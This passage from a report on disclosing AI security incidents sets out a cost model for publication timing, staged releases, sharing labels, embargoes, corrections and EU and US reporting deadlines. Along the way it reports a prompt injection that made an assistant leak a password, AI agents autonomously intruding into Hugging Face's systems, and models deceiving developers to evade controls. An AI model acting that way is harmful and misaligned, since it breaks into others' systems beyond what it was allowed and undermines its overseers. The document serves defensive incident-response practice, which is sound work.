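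The text of a prompt injection is often all someone needs to repeat the attack. Other firms could search for the enquiry used against the travel agency's assistant as an indicator of compromise, but anyone could also copy and send it. The agency could give the exact text to companies that make mail filters and tell everyone else only that an assistant had sent out a password after reading outside mail. Firms could restrict their own assistants without seeing the text.

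### A simple model of timing

A small model shows how the first two costs, delay and error, determine the best time to publish. All the numbers in it are invented, and the units of cost are arbitrary.

Suppose each day of waiting costs h, because defenders do not yet have the advice. If analysts published a claim immediately, it would have a probability p of being wrong. Investigation reduces that probability at a rate k, so after t days it is p·e^(−kt). Publishing a wrong claim costs c. The expected total cost of publishing after t days is:

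C(t) = ht + c·p·e^(−kt)

Another day's wait is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected cost of error by more than h. Setting the derivative of C to zero gives the best delay:

t* = (1/k)·ln(kpc/h)

If kpc ≤ h, the best delay is zero. The table applies the formula to two claims about the same incident, one about how to prevent a similar attack and the other about who was responsible.

| | Mitigation | Attribution |
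|---|---|---|
| Cost of each day's delay (h) | 5 | 1 |
| Chance of error at the start (p) | 40% | 50% |
| Rate at which investigation removes errors (k) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cost of publishing a wrong claim (c) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Best delay (t*) | 2.8 days | 39 days |
| Chance of error at that point | 10% | 1% |
| Expected total cost | 24 | 49 |

The mitigation is ready to publish much sooner than the attribution because delaying it is very harmful and its chance of error halves every 1.4 days. The attribution's chance of error takes about a week to halve, and a false accusation does ten times as much harm as a wrong mitigation.

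Analysts should therefore publish the mitigation and the attribution separately. The best time to publish a combined report would be after about 21 days, which is too late for the mitigation and too early for the attribution. The combined report would have an expected loss of 187, compared with a total of 73 if each claim is published at its own best time.

Some advice should be published immediately. Suppose a day's delay does 20 units of harm (h), the advice has a 5% chance of being wrong (p), and an error does 10 units of harm (c). Then kpc is far below h at any plausible rate of investigation (k). Hugging Face's advice to replace access tokens was probably of this kind, since replacing a token unnecessarily does little harm.

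The model also gives a stopping rule, which is to publish once the chance of error falls to h/(kc). This threshold is 10% for the mitigation and 1% for the attribution. It does not depend on p, so analysts need an honest estimate of how reliable the claim is now, but not of how unreliable their first guess was.

A slow investigation is not necessarily a reason to wait longer. If k for the mitigation fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the best delay would still be 2.8 days, but the chance of error would then be 20% instead of 10%. If k fell to 0.125, the best delay would be zero, because waiting would no longer reduce the risk of error enough to justify the delay. An analyst whose investigation has stalled may do better to publish the advice and explain the doubts.

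### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the help that publication can give attackers. Including it would favour delaying the technical details, but not necessarily the advice, because analysts can often publish the advice without them.

It also assumes that every day of delay does the same harm. CrowdStrike found that most of the exploitation it saw of flaws with public attack code came within 48 hours of the code's release. In such a case, h is very high for two days and then drops, so advice published on the third day is too late to prevent most of the attacks.

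Evidence also arrives unevenly. In the Hugging Face case, a few matching credentials and a server name revealed in one day whose agents were responsible. An analyst who expects decisive evidence tomorrow should wait for it, even if the formula gives today as the publication date. Publication can also produce evidence, because other victims may recognise the attack and come forward.

A company that discloses an incident suffers the embarrassment, while delay mostly harms other companies. If the company considers only the harm to itself, it will wait longer than would be best for everyone.

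The model's most important omission is correction, since it treats a published claim as final. If analysts can correct a mistake before many readers act on it, a wrong claim does less harm. Reducing c for the mitigation from 100 to 20 would cut the best delay from 2.8 days to zero. Good correction practice therefore lets analysts publish earlier. It helps much less with attribution, because a correction may not restore the reputation of a falsely accused company.

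### Releasing findings in stages

In a staged release, analysts publish what they have established so far and add to it later. The table shows how the travel agency might do this.

| Stage | Timing | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Within the hour | The supplier | An outsider may have your password, so change it |
| First notice | One to three days | Other travel firms | A message made our assistant disclose a password. Keep passwords out of folders that an assistant can open. We have not confirmed how the message arrived |
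| Technical report | A few weeks | Security teams | The sequence of techniques, the relevant logs and ways to detect the attack |
| Final account | Months | Everyone | The cause, who was responsible if known, and which earlier statements have changed |

The private warning comes first because the supplier is in immediate danger and can act on one fact. The agency does not need to know how the attack worked before sending it. If the agency published first, the outsider might read the notice and use the password before the supplier changed it.

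A first notice should separate what investigators know from what they are still checking, and give the date of the next update. Hugging Face did the first part when it left open whether the intruder had reached customers' data. MITRE's unfinished OpenClaw entries gave no date for the next update.

Promising a date for the next update also makes it harder for a company to use a continuing investigation as an excuse to withhold facts. A company can truthfully say "We are still investigating" for months, and the facts it leaves out may be the most embarrassing ones. If it promises an update on 1 September and publishes nothing, customers and reporters have a specific reason to ask why.

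Publishing in stages has drawbacks too. Each instalment takes time from people who may still be repairing the damage. Many readers will see only the first, since it usually gets the most attention. The first notice therefore has to make sense on its own, and urgent advice should not wait for the technical report.

#### Sharing labels

Between the private warning and public release, analysts often share findings with a limited group. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to tell recipients how far they may pass information on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the standard. It has used the following labels since version 2.0 in 2022.

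| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The travel agency might label the supplier's name RED, the exact text of the malicious enquiry AMBER and the general advice CLEAR. If each were in a separate document, the advice could be shared without the rest.

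TLP does not limit how recipients use the information. A security team that looks up an attacker's server, for example, may reveal that someone has discovered it. The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) states which actions a recipient may take, from analysis that outsiders cannot detect to openly blocking or contacting the server.

Both protocols work because a recipient who ignores the label may receive nothing next time, but neither can physically stop a leak. AI tools make accidental breaches easier, because an employee who pastes an AMBER report into an online chatbot for a summary has sent it to another company. Organisations that exchange labelled reports should agree beforehand which AI services, if any, their staff may use to read them.

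#### Embargoes

An embargo is an agreement to withhold details of a flaw until a set time, usually the release of a fix. It is most useful when only the researcher and the manufacturer know about the flaw. If someone is already exploiting it, an embargo can keep other attackers from learning the method, but it also keeps potential victims from learning about the attack.

The EU has had to write rules for this dilemma. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers report exploited flaws to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which normally forwards the report without delay to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. The European Commission allows the first CSIRT to hold a report back because of its contents only if the security risks of sharing outweigh the benefits and a label such as TLP or PAP would not reduce those risks enough.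 At least one of these conditions must also apply:

- the manufacturer expects to provide an effective mitigation, such as an update or advice to users, within 72 hours;
- the report contains enough information for someone to build an attack;
- the CSIRT can share part of the report, and that part is enough for the others to reduce the risk;
- the CSIRT learned of the flaw while acting as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure, and the parties have not yet agreed to share it.

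Under the first condition, the CSIRT must forward the report if the manufacturer misses the 72-hour deadline. The second condition has no fixed limit, and the delay can continue until a mitigation is available. A slow manufacturer could therefore keep other countries' CSIRTs uninformed for a long time, although the delay must last no longer than strictly necessary.

A CSIRT may also withhold a report from a particular counterpart if it has good reason to doubt that the counterpart can keep it secret, for instance because intruders recently broke into the counterpart's systems. This is sensible because a collection of reports on unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

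These rules cover sharing between authorities, not publication, but analysts could use the same tests. The third condition is the most useful for AI incidents because it allows authorities to share some of the information instead of withholding all of it. The rules also count advice to users as a possible mitigation, which matters for prompt injection. An embargo might never end if it had to last until someone patched language models' tendency to follow injected instructions, but it could end within days if it only had to last until an assistant's maker had told customers which tool to switch off.

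### Version numbers and corrections

Readers can rely on an early report more safely if they can see when it changes. The simplest method is to give each version a number and a date, and to list the changes at the top. The travel agency's list might look like this:

| Version | Date | Change | What readers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 March | First notice | Keep passwords out of folders that an assistant can open |
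| 1.1 | 5 March | Corrected the time of the attack from 09:00 to 19:00 | Search logs for the evening as well |
| 2.0 | 9 March | The instructions were in a brochure, not a booking enquiry | Screen attachments too. The advice on passwords has not changed |

The last column is the most important because someone who has already acted on version 1.0 needs to know whether to do anything else, without having to compare two documents. A new whole number could mean that the advice has changed, while a decimal means a smaller correction. Even a small correction can require action, as version 1.1 does, because firms that searched only their morning logs would have missed the attack.

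A correction that gives both the old and the new wording, as Anthropic's did for GTG-1002, shows readers how large the error was. But Anthropic put its correction at the end of the post, where people who read only the opening would have missed it, and ESET's PromptLock update appeared under a headline that still suggested a real attack. A correction should appear wherever the error did, including the headline and any summary.

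Corrections also have to reach people who will never return to the page. If 5,000 firms act on a mistaken notice and 40% of them see the correction, 3,000 will continue to follow the wrong advice. A publisher should send the correction through every channel it used for the original notice, and contact the organisations it warned privately. If other websites have summarised the first version, the publisher can do little about those summaries, and search engines and chatbots may continue to repeat them.

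Corrections to indicators of compromise can spread automatically. STIX 2.1, the format MITRE based its incident-sharing scheme on, records when an entry was last modified and lets the entry's creator mark it as revoked. A security product that imports the update can then stop searching for the indicator. The creator can also give an indicator an expiry date, which is useful for network addresses because an innocent company may later take over an attacker's old address.

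Publishers should keep old versions available. An organisation that took a system offline because of version 1.0 may later have to explain the decision to customers or a court. Other analysts can use the old versions to measure which kinds of early statement tend to be wrong. But if the first version included something dangerous, such as a working attack or a victim's password, the publisher should remove that part and note the removal.

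### Legal deadlines that build in stages

Several laws now require companies to report before they have finished investigating. Most let companies keep the first report brief and answer harder questions later.

| Law or code | First report | What comes later |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Early warning within 24 hours | Fuller notification within 72 hours, then a final report |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Early warning within 24 hours | Fuller notification within 72 hours, then a final report a month after that |
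| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An amended report if the developer chooses |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | No fixed schedule |

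#### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied to manufacturers of digital products since 11 September 2026. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, launched a single online platform for the reports (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027, but according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, the reporting duties already cover products that companies put on the market before that date.

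The early warning for an exploited flaw requires very little. The manufacturer must identify, where applicable, the EU countries where it knows the product is available, according to Better Regulation's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024). Within 72 hours, it must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, what it has done in response and what users can do. It must also indicate, where applicable, how sensitive it considers the information, according to Prighter's *Chapter 2*, which reproduces the Act. This helps the CSIRT decide whether to delay sharing the information.

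The Act requires information about the attacker only in the final report, and only where available. The timing model gives the same order, with advice for users after three days and attribution much later or not at all.

The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. For a severe incident, ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a deadline of one month after the 72-hour notification. If the manufacturer never finds a way to reduce the risk from a flaw, the 14 days never begin, so they do not limit the length of the whole investigation.

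The Act fits some AI incidents badly. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if a malicious actor is using it, so the researchers' four OpenClaw demonstrations would not have triggered the duty to report on their own. It is also unclear whether an AI agent that breaks into a system without being instructed to would count as a malicious actor, though the break-in might still be reportable as a severe incident.

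NIS2 applies to organisations in critical sectors, and Truesec's *CRA Reporting Starts on 11 September* compares its staged timetable with the Cyber Resilience Act's. Under NIS2, an organisation must state in its early warning whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds an initial assessment of severity and impact, with indicators of compromise where available. The final report includes the likely root cause. If the incident is still ongoing after a month, the organisation sends a progress report and completes the final one later.

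If these deadlines had applied to Hugging Face from 13 July, when it shut the agents out, the early warning would have been due on 14 July and the fuller notification on 16 July, the day it published its first disclosure. The final report would have been due by 16 August, ten days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published the accounts that explained much of the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face could have met all three deadlines, but its final report would have had to leave some of the causes unexplained.

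#### Rules for AI developers

The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the serious-incident reports that the EU's AI Act requires. Signatories report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within 10, and other serious harm to people, property or the environment within 15.

The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the agents first entered Hugging Face's systems. A reporting deadline cannot make up for slow detection, and a company that monitors its agents poorly may get more time before it has to report.

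SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models and defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, so data theft by agents might not qualify if nobody was hurt. The definition also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law's fifteen-day reporting deadline gives a developer enough time to establish the basic facts, but it is too long for a warning to other potential victims.

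New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter period. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, so they can take time deciding whether an event qualifies before the deadline starts. The EU's cybersecurity laws allow less delay because their first deadline starts when the organisation becomes aware of the event, and the early warning can include suspicions.

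The reports due under these deadlines go to authorities, so a company can meet any of them without giving other defenders useful advice. The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring public guidance because, according to Mondaq, manufacturers must also notify affected users and, where appropriate, all users. Everyone else gets guidance only if the company, the authority or an outside analyst publishes it.

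### AI-assisted research notes

AI can produce an analysis of a disclosure almost immediately. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes security research notes produced with AI assistance. The notes carry a disclaimer and label the source of each claim.

The Alliance also publishes guidance that relies on its members' experience. On 28 July 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) released a briefing on the Hugging Face intrusion from its community of chief information security officers, 12 days after Hugging Face's first disclosure and one day after the technical timeline. The title, *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post Mortem*, indicates that readers should expect changes. In the announcement, the Alliance is less cautious and calls the intrusion the first publicly documented fully autonomous cyberattack. Security teams gain nothing from learning quickly that an attack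 was the first of its kind, so in the timing model such a claim has a cost of delay close to zero and should wait.

Disclaimers on AI-assisted notes disclose how the publisher made them, but they don't help readers find the mistakes. A general warning applies equally to a date copied correctly from a company's statement and to a technique that the model invented. Readers have to either check everything or trust everything, and those in a hurry will probably trust everything. Publishers would help readers more by saying what a person had checked, for example that an analyst had compared every date and number with the original source but had not reviewed the list of techniques.

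Source labels help readers decide how much to trust each claim. A company's statement about its own servers deserves more trust than its guess about an attacker's motive, and both deserve more than an AI model's inference from a news report. A reader with ten minutes can check only the claims behind the recommendation that is most expensive to follow.

Labels cannot prevent every error, as Howroyd's post shows. A note could correctly attribute one set of facts to Hugging Face and the other to OpenAI, but still repeat the post's mistake of treating the two disclosures as separate attacks. A publisher should therefore also label the inferences that connect its sources, such as "we assume that these are different incidents", so that an editor knows to check them.

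Several fast notes on the same incident can create false confidence. Ten notes from different organisations provide only one piece of evidence if they all draw on the same company's press release. The problem gets worse when AI tools use earlier notes as sources, because a mistake can then reappear with a new citation. Labels should point to the original statement, and a publisher that corrects one note should check all its later notes for the same claim.

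In the timing model, k depends on how quickly investigators learn about the incident, so writing faster does not by itself make a claim more reliable. Even if the AI could write the note in a minute, publishing the mitigation after six hours would have an expected loss of about 37, compared with 24 after 2.8 days. Using AI to investigate, as Hugging Face did with the attacker's log, increases k and can justify publishing earlier.
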